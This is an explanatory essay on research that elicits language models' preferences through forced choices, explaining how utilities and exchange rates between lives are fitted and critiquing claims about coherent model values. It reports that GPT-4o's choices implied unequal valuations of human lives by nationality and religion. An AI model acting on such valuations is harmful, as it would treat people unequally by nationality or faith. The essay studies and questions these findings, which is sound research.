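# Language model value systems that match no human population

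## What the claim says and what has to be shown

Researchers ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which of two outcomes is better, and study thousands of the answers as they would study a person's values. The best-known result comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which reported that the choices of OpenAI's model GPT-4o implied that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. As far as anyone has shown, nobody deliberately trained the model to value lives this way.

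The list accompanying *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, a later informal replication by Arctotherium, ranks the eleven nationalities in the comparison from most to least valued: Nigerians, Pakistanis, Indians, Brazilians, Chinese, Japanese, Italians, French, Germans, Britons and Americans. This is close to the order of the countries by income per head, from poorest to richest. Interpreting this strange result depends on several questions that headlines about it tend to merge.

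### From predicting text to a ratio of lives

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, they train a neural network to predict the next word (strictly, the next word fragment) across a very large collection of text, adjusting the network slightly after each error. The result is a base model, which continues a text in the same style, whether it is a sermon or a forum argument. Post-training then uses example answers, human ratings or automatic rewards to turn the base model into an assistant.

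The text used in the first stage comes from many authors. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) points to Reddit, whose users differ sharply from the general population, and argues that a model absorbs a skewed mixture of outlooks with no single perspective behind it. Researchers disagree about how much the second stage changes. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* cites earlier work to argue that post-training mostly alters style and format, while *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the values that current models express to post-training.

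To find out what models prefer, Mazeika and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, from the gift of a kayak to an asteroid strike, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. Each prompt asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allowed only "A" or "B" as the answer. This is a forced-choice question, and the model's answer is an elicited preference. The answers had no consequences, so economists would call them stated preferences, as opposed to preferences inferred from what people do when their choices have consequences.

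A utility is a number that the researcher gives to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Suppose a model picks a kayak over ten dollars, and ten dollars over a job as a fry cook. The utilities 3, 2 and 1 describe those choices, and so do 300, 20 and 1, because ranking the outcomes doesn't show how far apart they are. To estimate the distances, researchers repeat each choice many times. If a model picks one outcome over another in 99 runs out of 100, the statistical fit places the two further apart than if the split had been 55 to 45.

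Coherence is the degree to which all of a model's choices fit one ranking. Choices can fail to fit because of gaps, where the model has no settled choice, or cycles, where it picks x over y, y over z, and then z over x. A model that tossed a coin each time would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three options. Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in fewer than 1% of such sets for the largest models. This is impressive, but a model can be coherent whether its values are good or bad.

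*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) defines an exchange rate as how much of one thing an agent would give up for another. Here the things are lives saved in different countries. The researchers offer outcomes with varying numbers of lives, fit a utility curve for each country, and find the numbers at which two curves give the same utility. If saving ten Americans has the same utility as saving one Japanese person, the rate is ten to one. Utilities have no natural unit, so doubling them all would change neither the choices they imply nor the exchange rate.

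GPT-4o did not state the ratio unprompted, and nobody needs to ask the model for it. Mazeika and colleagues remark that the same model may deny any preference between countries when asked directly. The ratio appears only in the pattern across many answers, so the claim depends heavily on the method.

### Three claims in one headline

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, wrote in its own summary for general readers, *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval*, that AI systems have "implicit, structured worldviews that influence their decision-making". People who repeat the finding usually assert that the preferences are coherent, that they match no human group, and that they are the model's own values. Any of these claims could be true while the others were false.

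Coherence needs the least evidence, since the model's choices are enough to test it. The choices should contain few cycles, a ranking fitted to some of them should predict the rest, and the result should hold when the two options swap places. Mazeika and colleagues ran these tests, and the larger models did well. But the tests don't show whether a model's values match those of any human population, since a model that had exactly copied the preferences of the average Belgian would also pass.

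Showing that the preferences match no human group requires real respondents who answer the same questions, in numbers large enough to split by country, religion, politics and so on. On the value of lives, Mazeika and colleagues had no such respondents. The people in their study were simulated by another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, which answered as politicians and as a citizens' assembly of Americans drawn from census data. So the claim that the ten-to-one rate is unique rests on a guess that no real population would produce it. The guess may well be right, but people who tell a pollster that all lives count equally might show patterns of their own after several hundred forced choices, and we can't know without testing them.

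The claim that a model's values match no human population depends on the claim that those values are coherent. Answers chosen by coin toss would also match no human population, but they would not express a value system.

Calling the values the model's own is a much stronger claim. The preferences would have to persist when the wording, the task and the stakes change, and show up in what the model does. Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence of this. The rankings stayed much the same across seven languages and various rewordings. When the largest models answered open questions in free text, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also predict the utilities from activity inside the networks.

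Trhlik and colleagues tested what those checks left open. They placed the same kind of choice inside a task, such as writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and collected over 1.2 million decisions from five models. The broad ordering of outcomes stayed the same, but the exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47. GPT-4o was not among the five, but a shift of that size would turn a rate of ten into about four or about twenty-five. The finding became famous for the claim that a model values lives at fixed exchange rates, and this result weakens that claim more than the claim that the model has a rough ranking.

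### What it means to match no one

"No human population" is also a loose phrase. In its weakest sense, it means only that a model departs from the majority. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024), an early example, tested models on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare. The models' answers differed from people's, sometimes very strongly. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), people within each country varied widely in the answers they preferred, while the models leaned towards secular values and self-expression in nearly every language. Plenty of people share that lean, so a model can be unrepresentative of a country and still express views that many people there find ordinary.

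In a stronger sense, the claim means that the model differs from every subgroup that anyone has surveyed. Santurkar (2023) allowed for this possibility by asking "Whose opinions (if any) do language models reflect?" Zhang and colleagues compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. Most of the models differed more from their closest country than the two most dissimilar countries differed from each other.

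A model can match no country and still resemble a fair number of individuals, because each country is represented by an average. Zhang and colleagues also sorted the respondents into five types of person, and they place the models' centre close to the type high in stimulation, power and self-direction, which makes up about a tenth of the human sample.

A model can also match no human population when millions of people share each of its answers but no one shares the whole set. *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (2025) found strong biases that varied at random from one topic to the next, which might produce such a combination.

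In its strongest sense, the claim is about how values relate to one another. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged ten basic human values in a circle, in which neighbours such as benevolence and universalism go together and opposites such as benevolence and achievement conflict. A model could give an ordinary answer to each question even if its answers did not relate to one another in this way. Its values would then be organised along different dimensions from people's.

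Whether models do this is unsettled. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026), Zheng, Ren and colleagues had 35 people and 12 models rank the same 140 moral statements under the same constraints, and found that a good overall match with the human structure could hide distortions in parts of it. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that the tested models' answers lacked the correlations on which theories such as Schwartz's depend. On the other side, *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) looked for directions inside a model that correspond to Schwartz's ten values and found them arranged much like his circle. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) found human-like harmonies and oppositions even in a five-factor scheme made specially for language models.

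People also take nationality into account when they decide whom to help, so GPT-4o's exchange rates between lives do not require an alien value structure. GPT-4o looks unusual in how much weight it gives each nationality. The result therefore belongs with the claim about surveyed subgroups, which surveys of people could confirm.

### Four explanations

If the pattern does turn out to match no human population, there are four broad explanations, and each gives a different reason why a Nigerian life would rank above an American one.

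The pattern may be an artifact of the question's form. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same eleven countries on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. GPT-4o chose the middle every time, but removing the midpoint brought back an unequal ranking. This is good evidence that the form of the question contributes a great deal, though I don't think it settles the matter. If the model were truly indifferent, its forced choices should average out to an even split once the options swap places. They did not, so some lean remains. Even a slight lean can become a large ratio if the model's answers respond only weakly to the number of lives.

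A training artifact is a stable pattern that training produced unintentionally and that has no reasons behind it. Perhaps the pre-training text often describes suffering in poor countries, or perhaps human raters rewarded sympathy for disadvantaged groups and the model extended it to a question nobody had in mind. Mazeika and colleagues suspect the pattern comes from the pre-training data, because the utilities of different companies' models grow more alike as the models get larger. If the pattern is a training artifact, it should survive rewording, and researchers should be able to find the stage of training that introduces it.

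Developers may have deliberately designed some of a model's values. Zhang and colleagues attribute the tight clustering of current models to alignment practices that deliberately keep them stable and controllable. But a company can want an open-minded, even-tempered assistant without wanting it to value people differently by nationality. Evidence that a developer intended a particular preference would be a written policy calling for it or training examples that reward it.

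The remaining explanation is that the model has reached a view by reflection. A reflective view is what someone would believe if they were fully informed, reasoned soundly, and adjusted their principles and particular judgments to fit each other. It can differ from the consensus, meaning what most people in a stated population believe, as it did wherever most people accepted slavery. A view that matches no population is therefore not wrong for that reason alone. A defender of GPT-4o could say that its ordering gives priority to the worse off. That principle has serious supporters, but Japan and the United States are both rich countries, and it is hard to see what hardship of the average Japanese person would justify a factor of ten.

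These explanations can also combine. For example, a forced choice might magnify a slight leaning that came from the training text.

### The order of the work

The order of the tests matters because they build on one another. Investigators first elicit the model's choices and check that they fit one ranking, since without one there is no exchange rate to explain. They convert the ranking into exchange rates and compare these with the answers of real people. Then they vary the question to detect test artifacts, and vary the task for evidence on whether the values are the model's own. They trace any values that hold up back through training to see whether they arose by accident or were intended. Finally, they judge whether those values express consensus, reflection or neither, which takes moral argument as well as measurement.

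## Eliciting preferences and testing whether they form one ranking

The exchange rates between lives come from a ranking built from thousands of answers to one short question. Several later studies reuse Mazeika and colleagues' procedure, so they share its strengths and weaknesses.

### Asking the question

The 500 outcomes include some about the model ("You receive a horse"), the world ("Global poverty rates decline by 10%"), and AI systems, such as a group of AIs gaining citizenship in Japan. The prompt introduces the two options as "observations about the state of the world". Of the 23 models, 18 were open models that anyone can download and five were proprietary, including GPT-4o.

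Whether an observation is good or bad news depends on what one already believes, and the prompt doesn't specify those beliefs. Mazeika and colleagues list this as a limitation. A model that assumed cancer had already been cured might assign little utility to the observation that it has been cured.

Models often refuse to choose in difficult ethical cases, and every refusal would leave a gap in the data. Forcing a choice avoids this but leaves no direct way to record indifference. One-letter answers keep the compute per query low, which matters when there are many thousands of queries, but they capture only the model's immediate response, without any written reasoning.

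A language model's answers are partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random. At the default temperature of 1.0, which Mazeika and colleagues used, the same prompt can produce "A" once and "B" the next time. They therefore asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order. If a model picks the kayak in 16 of the 20 answers, they record an 80% preference for it. Twenty answers can't distinguish a 97% preference from a 99.9% one, though the researchers report that asking more often barely changed the utilities. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) borrows their procedure but, instead of sampling answers, uses the probability that the network assigns to each one. This is more precise, but it only works when researchers can see those probabilities.

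Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so asking about each pair 20 times would take about 2.5 million queries per model. Mazeika and colleagues asked about 8,965 pairs, roughly 7% of the total. They started with random pairs, arranged so that each outcome appeared twice, and fitted provisional utilities. They then added pairs in batches of 500, refitting after each batch. They favoured outcomes with few comparisons so far and pairs with close utilities, because a comparison with a predictable answer adds little information. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) had only 144 scenarios, so it could cover all 10,296 pairs, ten times each.

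### Turning answers into utilities

The next step is to find utilities that would explain the recorded percentages. Mazeika and colleagues use a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of an outcome as a bell curve. Each time the question comes up, the statistical model draws one value from each outcome's curve, and the higher value wins. The curve for outcome x has a mean μ(x), its typical utility, and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much the utility wobbles. The predicted chance that the language model picks x over y is

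P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ converts a distance into a probability using the standard bell curve. Φ(0) is 50%, and larger distances bring it closer to 100%.

Suppose x has a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.36, while y has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.64. The means differ by 0.8 and the square root of the summed variances is 1, so the language model should pick x with probability Φ(0.8/1), about 79%, or in roughly 16 answers out of 20. If both variances were four times as large, the square root would be 2, and the prediction would fall to Φ(0.8/2), about 66%, with the same means.

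A computer starts from guesses for all the means and variances, compares the predicted percentages with the observed ones, and adjusts the guesses until the match stops improving. With 500 outcomes, it estimates 1,000 numbers.

The answers do not determine the zero point or the scale of the utilities. In the example above, doubling both means and adding 5 gives 7.0 and 5.4. If the standard deviations also double, the variances rise to 1.44 and 2.56, and the prediction is Φ(1.6/2), which is still 79%. So a negative utility doesn't show that a model regards an outcome as bad, and an outcome with a utility of 2 isn't twice as good as one with a utility of 1. Researchers set the zero point and the scale by convention. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* sets every variance to 1, so a 79% preference puts the means about 1.13 apart instead of 0.8.

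Relative distances are informative, but they depend on the assumption that the noise follows a bell curve. When a model gives the same answer 20 times out of 20, the data show only that the two outcomes are far apart. The size of the gap must be estimated by chaining together closer comparisons, which is another reason to focus the queries on close pairs.

### How well one ranking fits

The computer returns a best fit even for random answers, so the researchers have to check whether the fit is good. Mazeika and colleagues ran the same analysis on a chooser that picked "A" or "B" at random. The cycle rates below are converted from the logarithms they report.

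| Measure | GPT-4o | Random chooser |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out choices predicted correctly | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Average confidence | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Sets of three outcomes that form a cycle | about 2.5% | about 33% |

For the first measure, the researchers left randomly chosen pairs out of the fit and used them to test its predictions. A prediction is correct if the model more often picked the outcome with the higher fitted utility. This is the most important of the three tests because a fit that had only memorised the answers would fail it.

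Confidence is the share of the 20 answers that went to the more popular option, averaged over all pairs. The random chooser scores above 50% because 20 coin tosses seldom split ten to ten. The more common side comes up 58.8% of the time on average, almost exactly the reported figure. GPT-4o's 90.3% shows that it usually has a settled answer, though a chooser can be very decisive on each pair and still prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

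The cycle rate tests whether a model's preferences form one ranking. GPT-4o, the source of the famous exchange rate, was not among the models with rates below 1%, but its rate was far from both the random chooser's 33% and the 25% that fair coin tosses should give. Those two figures differ perhaps because of how the calculation treats ties.

All three measures improved with general capability, which the researchers gauged by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. The correlation was 0.76 for held-out accuracy, 0.87 for confidence and −0.79 for cycles. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge as models grow. But weak models are worse at reading the question and following instructions, so better comprehension may explain part of the trend.

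I think the 92% is solid evidence of a rough ranking, but weaker evidence for the fine distinctions that exchange rates depend on. Most random pairs from a list that includes both a coffee mug and an asteroid strike are easy to decide, so the errors probably cluster among the close calls. The measure also checks only whether the fit predicts the winner, so a prediction of 95% where the true figure is 55% still counts as correct. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) distinguishes two standards. The weaker one requires the model to decide each pair in line with a single order at least half the time, and the stricter one requires at least 90%. The 79% preference in the worked example meets only the weaker standard.

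The researchers then tested gambles instead of guaranteed outcomes. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, a gamble's utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If a model gives $100 a utility of 0.9 and receiving nothing a utility of −0.3, an even chance of either should have a utility of 0.3. The gap between measured and expected utilities was smaller in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.87 between capability and the gap. The gap also shrank with capability, though less steeply, when the prompt gave no probabilities and the model had to estimate them itself, such as the chance that a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028.

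This test is harder than the others because the distances between utilities come from how often a model switches its choice between guaranteed outcomes, and they need not predict how it treats risk. Still, a model could keep the gap fairly small just by ranking each gamble between its best and worst prize.

A related test examined whether models value some things as means to an end. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 small scenarios in which two starting points lead to two possible endings. In one, Bob has a 70% chance of promotion if he works hard and a 20% chance if he doesn't. In more capable models, the utilities of the starting points were more consistent with the endings they were likely to lead to. When the researchers swapped in unrealistic probabilities, so that hard work made promotion less likely, the fit was poor at every level of capability. The results may show that models value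 some things as means, but they may also show that the models were trained on a great deal of text in which hard work is a good thing and didn't adjust to the new probabilities.

### Always picking "A"

Models sometimes choose the same letter whichever outcome it stands for. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders of the options. At $10,000 it took the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it took the car. Mazeika and colleagues argue that the model expresses indifference by always picking "A" when the format has no option for it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same with "B".

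This is why the researchers average over both orders. A model that always picks "A" chooses each outcome in ten of 20 answers, which counts as an even split. Averaging made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices across a wide range of models, and the researchers consider this strong evidence for their interpretation.

The averaging is clearly right, but the evidence does not establish that answering "A" in both orders expresses indifference. A model with a fixed bias towards the letter "A", unrelated to indifference, would produce the same pattern with the money and the car. It would answer "A" whenever its preference was weaker than the bias, and pick its preferred outcome whenever the preference was stronger. Averaging would improve the fit in this case too, because the bias favours each outcome half the time and cancels out. But some of the recorded ties would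 then be weak preferences that the bias had hidden.

Smaller steps in the amount of money would help show whether GPT-4o is indifferent between the money and the car. If it is indifferent at $3,000 and prefers more money to less, it should take $3,500 over the car. If it kept answering "A" at $2,500, $3,000 and $3,500, it could not be indifferent at all three amounts. Either its tendency to answer "A" is hiding a preference, or it has no ranking of the two options. A utility function can represent indifference, but not a missing ranking. The published example can't settle the question because it has only three amounts, with a factor of ten between the lowest and the highest.

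For lives, Khan and colleagues' midpoint result gives the indifference reading some support, but GPT-4o's forced choices stayed uneven after averaging.

### Results from newer models

Most of the original 23 models date from 2023 and 2024. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the fit on seven more recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They used four lists of outcomes, covering religions, animal species, countries and political policies. Across the 28 combinations of model and list, held-out accuracy averaged 94.4% and never fell below 88.9%. The average was 93.4% on the countries list, where each outcome was a number of people of some nationality saved from terminal illness.

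So the basic result replicates and isn't specific to GPT-4o. The country figure is high partly because the options differ in the number of lives saved, and almost any sensible ranking puts a thousand above ten. High accuracy on that list is compatible with either large or quite small exchange rates between nationalities.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a more demanding test and got less favorable results. A model that prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 of the original outcomes and had another language model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, forming a seven-rung ladder. After checking the ladders, they compared every rung with 30 fixed outcomes, 20 times each. A ladder passed against a given outcome if its win rate never fell as the versions improved.

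With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 passed in 41.3% of cases, the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini in 54.1% and the smallest version, Nano, in 25.3%. When the models could reason first, the figures rose to 58.6%, 74.3% and 58.2%. Mini was more coherent than the full model with and without reasoning, and reasoning helped more than size did. Among the older models, which ranged from tiny to large, coherence rose with capability. The GPT-5.4 results are compatible with that trend but suggest that it does not continue automatically.

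The pass rates understate how consistent the models' preferences are, because a single dip, even by one answer in 20, fails the whole ladder. A model with consistent preferences and a little noise in its answers would fail fairly often. The measure can also be too lenient, because a ladder that loses every comparison on every rung never dips and so passes. Comparing the pass rates with reasoning on and off is more informative than the absolute figures, though if reasoning makes answers more decisive, it will also remove some of the small dips.

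Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, question the assumption that a model's noisy choices reflect a single ranking. They had seven open models compare 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice, which US city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. They then tested whether the choices followed a rule about strength of preference. If x usually beats y and y usually beats z, then x's win rate against z should be at least as high as the higher of those two win rates. The models broke this rule more than chance would allow, even when the researchers held the wording and the order of the options fixed.

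In one case, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. No single ranking can produce all three choices. Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several internally consistent rankings and that each answer draws on one of them. The combined answers can then form cycles, as a group's votes can even when each voter is consistent.

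A statistical fit with several rankings often predicted held-out choices better than a fit with one. On the car dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of nearly five rankings, while Gemma 4 31B needed one. Human answers to the same dilemmas needed about 2.6, though the answers came from many people.

I don't think this refutes the Thurstonian fit. The rule about strength of preference holds when the noise is the same for every outcome, but Mazeika and colleagues let each outcome have its own variance. Suppose x has a mean of 2 and a variance of 9, while y and z have means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.01. Then x beats y 63% of the time, y beats z practically always, and x beats z only 75% of the time. This breaks the rule even though all three outcomes fit on one ranking. But no choice of variances can explain cycles like the one with the athlete.

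Several models' answers to the factual tasks also required multiple rankings. OLMo 3 7B's required almost five for the populations of cities, which have one correct order and don't involve values. Some of the apparent plurality of values may therefore be shaky knowledge or inconsistent guessing. But if the several rankings are real, an exchange rate computed from the average might not describe any of them.

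None of these three studies includes the most capable models of late 2026. Zhou and Ackerman say that cost kept them from testing the latest frontier models.

### Regularity and goals

The main objection to *Utility Engineering*, which is compatible with all of its numbers, is that any complete ranking of a finite list has a utility function if it contains no cycles. Assigning 1 to the lowest outcome, 2 to the next, and so on produces one. Ajayi and colleagues report that philosophers often regard such representations as trivial.

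A program that always picked whichever outcome came first in the alphabet would be more coherent than GPT-4o on three measures. A fitted ranking would predict its held-out choices almost perfectly, its confidence would be 100%, and it would never produce a cycle. Nobody would say that the program wanted anything, though. A good fit shows that a language model's choices are regular, which is a real discovery because they could have been inconsistent, but it doesn't yet show that the model has goals.

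Mazeika and colleagues cite the theorem themselves, and in an appendix they describe utilities as a coordinate system for whatever values an agent has. Elsewhere they go much further and write that AIs "are acquiring their own goals and values" and that utility maximisation shapes their outputs. They support the stronger claim mainly with two findings, one from inside the networks and one from free-text answers.

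For the first, they trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's internal activity, to predict an outcome's fitted mean and variance from the activity that the outcome alone produced. The probes did little better than chance in Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, but came close to the accuracy of the ordinary fit in Llama 3.3 70B. So a large model appears to represent something like the value of an outcome before it has anything to compare it with.

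This makes it less likely that the ranking is just a by-product of the A-or-B format. But a network trained to predict human text needs to represent how favourably people talk about things, and a probe would find that information whether or not the network had any goals. To show that the network's choices depend on this information, researchers would have to alter the activity that encodes it and see whether the choices changed accordingly.

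The free-text test used questions such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models' answers matched the fitted utilities just over 60% of the time, which shows that the ranking carries over to a different format, as the alphabetical program's ranking probably wouldn't. In nearly 40% of answers, however, the model named something other than its supposed favourite. The answers are also still only stated preferences.

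The researchers also retrained Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2% to 90.6%. The share of open questions on which it named its highest-utility option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. The link between its ranking and its free-text answers therefore mostly survived the retraining, though that link was weak in this model to begin with.

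If the utilities were goals, a model should work harder for an outcome it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman tested this by having their seven models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. They told the models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the piece won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Other language models then judged the pieces without knowing which outcome each was written for.

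The pieces written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since pieces written after a direct plea for effort won 76.8% of the time.

When winning would fund something plainly harmful, the models' work got worse and won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no sponsor. This response suggests that the models did not simply dismiss the sponsor as imaginary. The test covers only how well a model writes, and a model could still act on its ranking when choosing between actions. Even so, the utilities did not motivate the models in this test, which is the most direct one here of whether they motivate anything.

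Much of the dispute over whether these models are "utility maximisers" comes from using the term in two senses. In the weak sense, a utility maximiser is anything whose choices fit a utility function, and large models roughly qualify, as would the alphabetical program. In the strong sense, described in the online essay *is strong coherence anti natural*, a system's decisions must approximate a search for the action with the highest expected value under a single fixed utility function over states of the world. The essay contrasts this with values that act as "contextual influences on decision making", which it describes as the usual case in people and animals.

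The lottery results modestly support the strong sense. The failed incentives, the ladders on which a better outcome does worse, and the free-text answers that depart from the ranking all count against it. I think contextual influences describe these models better. If so, a ranking fitted to answers in one format need not determine what the model does in another.

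## Turning preferences into exchange rates between lives

A ranking of 500 different outcomes can't yield an exchange rate, because each outcome, such as a kayak or an asteroid strike, appears in only one quantity. Mazeika and colleagues therefore wrote outcomes of the form "N units of X", where X might be a country, an animal species or a named person, and fitted a utility to each one in the usual way.

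Suppose a list has eleven countries and ten quantities of lives, which makes 110 outcomes. The default rule in the conference version of Mazeika and colleagues' paper is to compare 2N log₂ N pairs, where N is the number of outcomes. That is about 1,490 pairs, or nearly 30,000 answers at 20 per pair. Each outcome would appear in about 27 comparisons, some against other nationalities and some against a different number of people from the same country. The comparisons within a country show how strongly the model responds to the number of lives, and the exchange rate depends on this as much as on nationality.

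### The curve and the formula

For each country, the fitted utilities give a series of points, one for each number of lives. Mazeika and colleagues draw a curve through them with the equation

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so b is the utility of a single life. The slope, a, measures how strongly utility responds to the number of lives. A logarithm rises by about 2.3 every time N grows tenfold. With a slope of 0.5, the step from one life to ten therefore adds 1.15 to the utility, and so does the step from ten to a hundred.

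The exchange rate comes from setting two curves equal. With Japan as country 1 and the United States as country 2, this means

a₁ ln(N₁) + b₁ = a₂ ln(N₂) + b₂

If both countries have the same slope, a, the equation simplifies to

N₂ / N₁ = exp[(b₁ − b₂) / a]

where exp, the exponential function, reverses the natural logarithm.

Suppose a single Japanese life has a utility 1.15 higher than a single American life. With a slope of 0.5, the exponent is 1.15/0.5 = 2.3, and the rate is about ten American lives to one Japanese. With a slope of 1, the exponent is 1.15, and the rate is about 3.2 to one. A high rate can therefore come from a strong preference between nationalities or from a low slope, which means a weak response to the number of lives.

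At least two interpretations of the logarithm fit the same data. Taken literally, it implies that the hundredth life saved adds only about a seventieth as much as the second, which looks odd as an ethical view. The other interpretation is that the chooser gives every Japanese life a fixed worth, v₁, and every American life a fixed worth, v₂. It adds up the worth of the lives in each option and compares the totals by their ratio, so it distinguishes 100 from 200 exactly as well as one from two. Its utilities are a ln(vN), which equals a ln(N) + a ln(v). This is the researchers' curve with b = a ln(v), and the formula returns v₁/v₂.

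On this interpretation, the exchange rate is a ratio of values per life, and the logarithm describes only how sharply the chooser distinguishes quantities. Fixed values per life require every country to have the same slope, so the interpretation fails if the slopes differ.

### The choices behind "ten lives for one"

The Thurstonian model converts the curves back into predicted choices. If the variances of the two outcomes sum to 1, a utility gap of 1.15 means that the language model picks one Japanese life over one American life with probability Φ(1.15), or about 87%. The table compares three imaginary language models that all have an exchange rate of ten to one, but whose utility gaps between a Japanese and an American life are 0.23, 1.15 and 4.6. Each entry is the probability of saving the one Japanese person.

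| One Japanese life against | Slope 0.1 | Slope 0.5 | Slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 American life | 59% | 87% | over 99% |
| 2 American lives | 56% | 79% | over 99% |
| 5 American lives | 53% | 64% | 92% |
| 10 American lives | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 American lives | 47% | 36% | 8% |
| 100 American lives | 41% | 12% | under 1% |

The model with a slope of 2 is probably what most people imagine when they read that an AI values one life at ten others. It behaves as though each life had a fixed value, and would almost always give up two Americans for one Japanese person.

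The model with a slope of 0.1 barely favours either nationality, but it has the same exchange rate because it hardly responds to the number of lives. It would save one Japanese person over a hundred Japanese people about a third of the time. Its main fault is indifference to scale, though the exchange rate makes it look like national bias. If its slope fell to 0.05 while the lean stayed at 59%, the rate would rise to about 100 to one. A model that leaned slightly towards Japan and ignored numbers would have an infinite rate.

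So "ten lives for one" may restate a moderate preference, and the ratio alone doesn't show whether it does. A moderate preference doesn't imply a settled willingness to let nine people die for one, but it can still be a serious bias. When choosing between equal numbers of people, a model that gave nationality no weight should split its answers evenly, and 87% is far from even.

### When the slopes differ

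The fitted curves for two countries can have different slopes. Suppose the Japanese curve still has a slope of 0.5 and a height of 1.15 for one life, but the American curve has a slope of 0.4 and a height of zero for one life. One Japanese life then equals about 18 American lives. Ten Japanese lives equal about 315, a rate of 32 to one, and a hundred equal about 5,600, a rate of 56 to one.

If the American slope is 0.6 instead, the three rates are 6.8, 4.6 and 3.2. The curves cross at roughly 99,000 lives, and beyond that the model prefers saving the Americans. Neither case has a single exchange rate.

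The exchange rate also depends on where the calculation starts. With the American slope at 0.4, starting from ten Japanese lives gives a rate of 32 to one. Starting from ten American lives, which equal 0.63 of a Japanese life, gives 16 to one. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions, so the rate from Japan to the United States is the reciprocal of the rate from the United States to Japan. This lets them choose one reference country and express the others relative to it.

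When they average rates across several models or goods, they use the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. It suits ratios because rates of ten to one and one to ten average to one, whereas an ordinary average would give about five. The geometric mean of the rates of 32 and 16 is about 22.6. That is a reasonable compromise if a chart has room for only one figure, but it doesn't show that the rate rises with the number of lives.

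### Dropping poor fits

Mazeika and colleagues report that the logarithmic curve often fits very well. They leave an entity out of the exchange rates when its curve fits poorly, using a cutoff of 0.05 for the mean squared error, which is the average squared vertical distance between the points and the curve. A rule like this is necessary because if the points for a country vary erratically, or stop rising after a certain number of lives, we can learn little about the model's choices from where its curve meets another.

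A curve at the cutoff misses a typical point by about 0.22, the square root of 0.05. If the slope is 0.5, moving the whole curve up or down by that much would multiply or divide its exchange rates by about 1.6. If the slope is 0.1, the factor would be about nine. Errors at separate points partly cancel, so the actual uncertainty should be smaller, but the same cutoff is much stricter for steeper curves.

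The test also can't detect the problem in the first column of the table. If a model ignored the number of lives, its points would lie on a flat line, which the equation fits perfectly with a slope of zero. The error would be tiny, but the exchange rate would be meaningless. A low error shows only that the curve describes the utilities, so the reader still needs the slope to judge the rate.

### What the method found in GPT-4o

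The published chart of nationalities uses Japan as its reference. The five countries from Nigeria to China are above it, and the five from Italy to the United States are below. Arctotherium (2025) gives the widely quoted ratio of 20 to one between Nigerians and Americans when describing the same chart.

Together with the rate of about ten American lives for one Japanese life, this implies that one Nigerian life equals only about two Japanese lives. All the countries from Nigeria to Japan therefore fit within a factor of two, while Japan and the United States differ by a factor of ten. Both numbers are rounded, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the order of the countries follows national income and the size of the gaps does not, since Japan is far richer than Nigeria.

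Arctotherium adds that the 20-to-one figure came from the experiment's "deaths" measure. If the outcomes described people dying, as the name suggests, the utility curves would slope downwards as the number of deaths rose. The formula would still work, because the gap and the slope would both change sign.

GPT-4o's exchange rates between religions show a similar spread. Muslim lives rank highest, followed by those of atheists, Jews, Hindus, Buddhists and Christians. At these rates, about ten Christian lives equal one atheist life.

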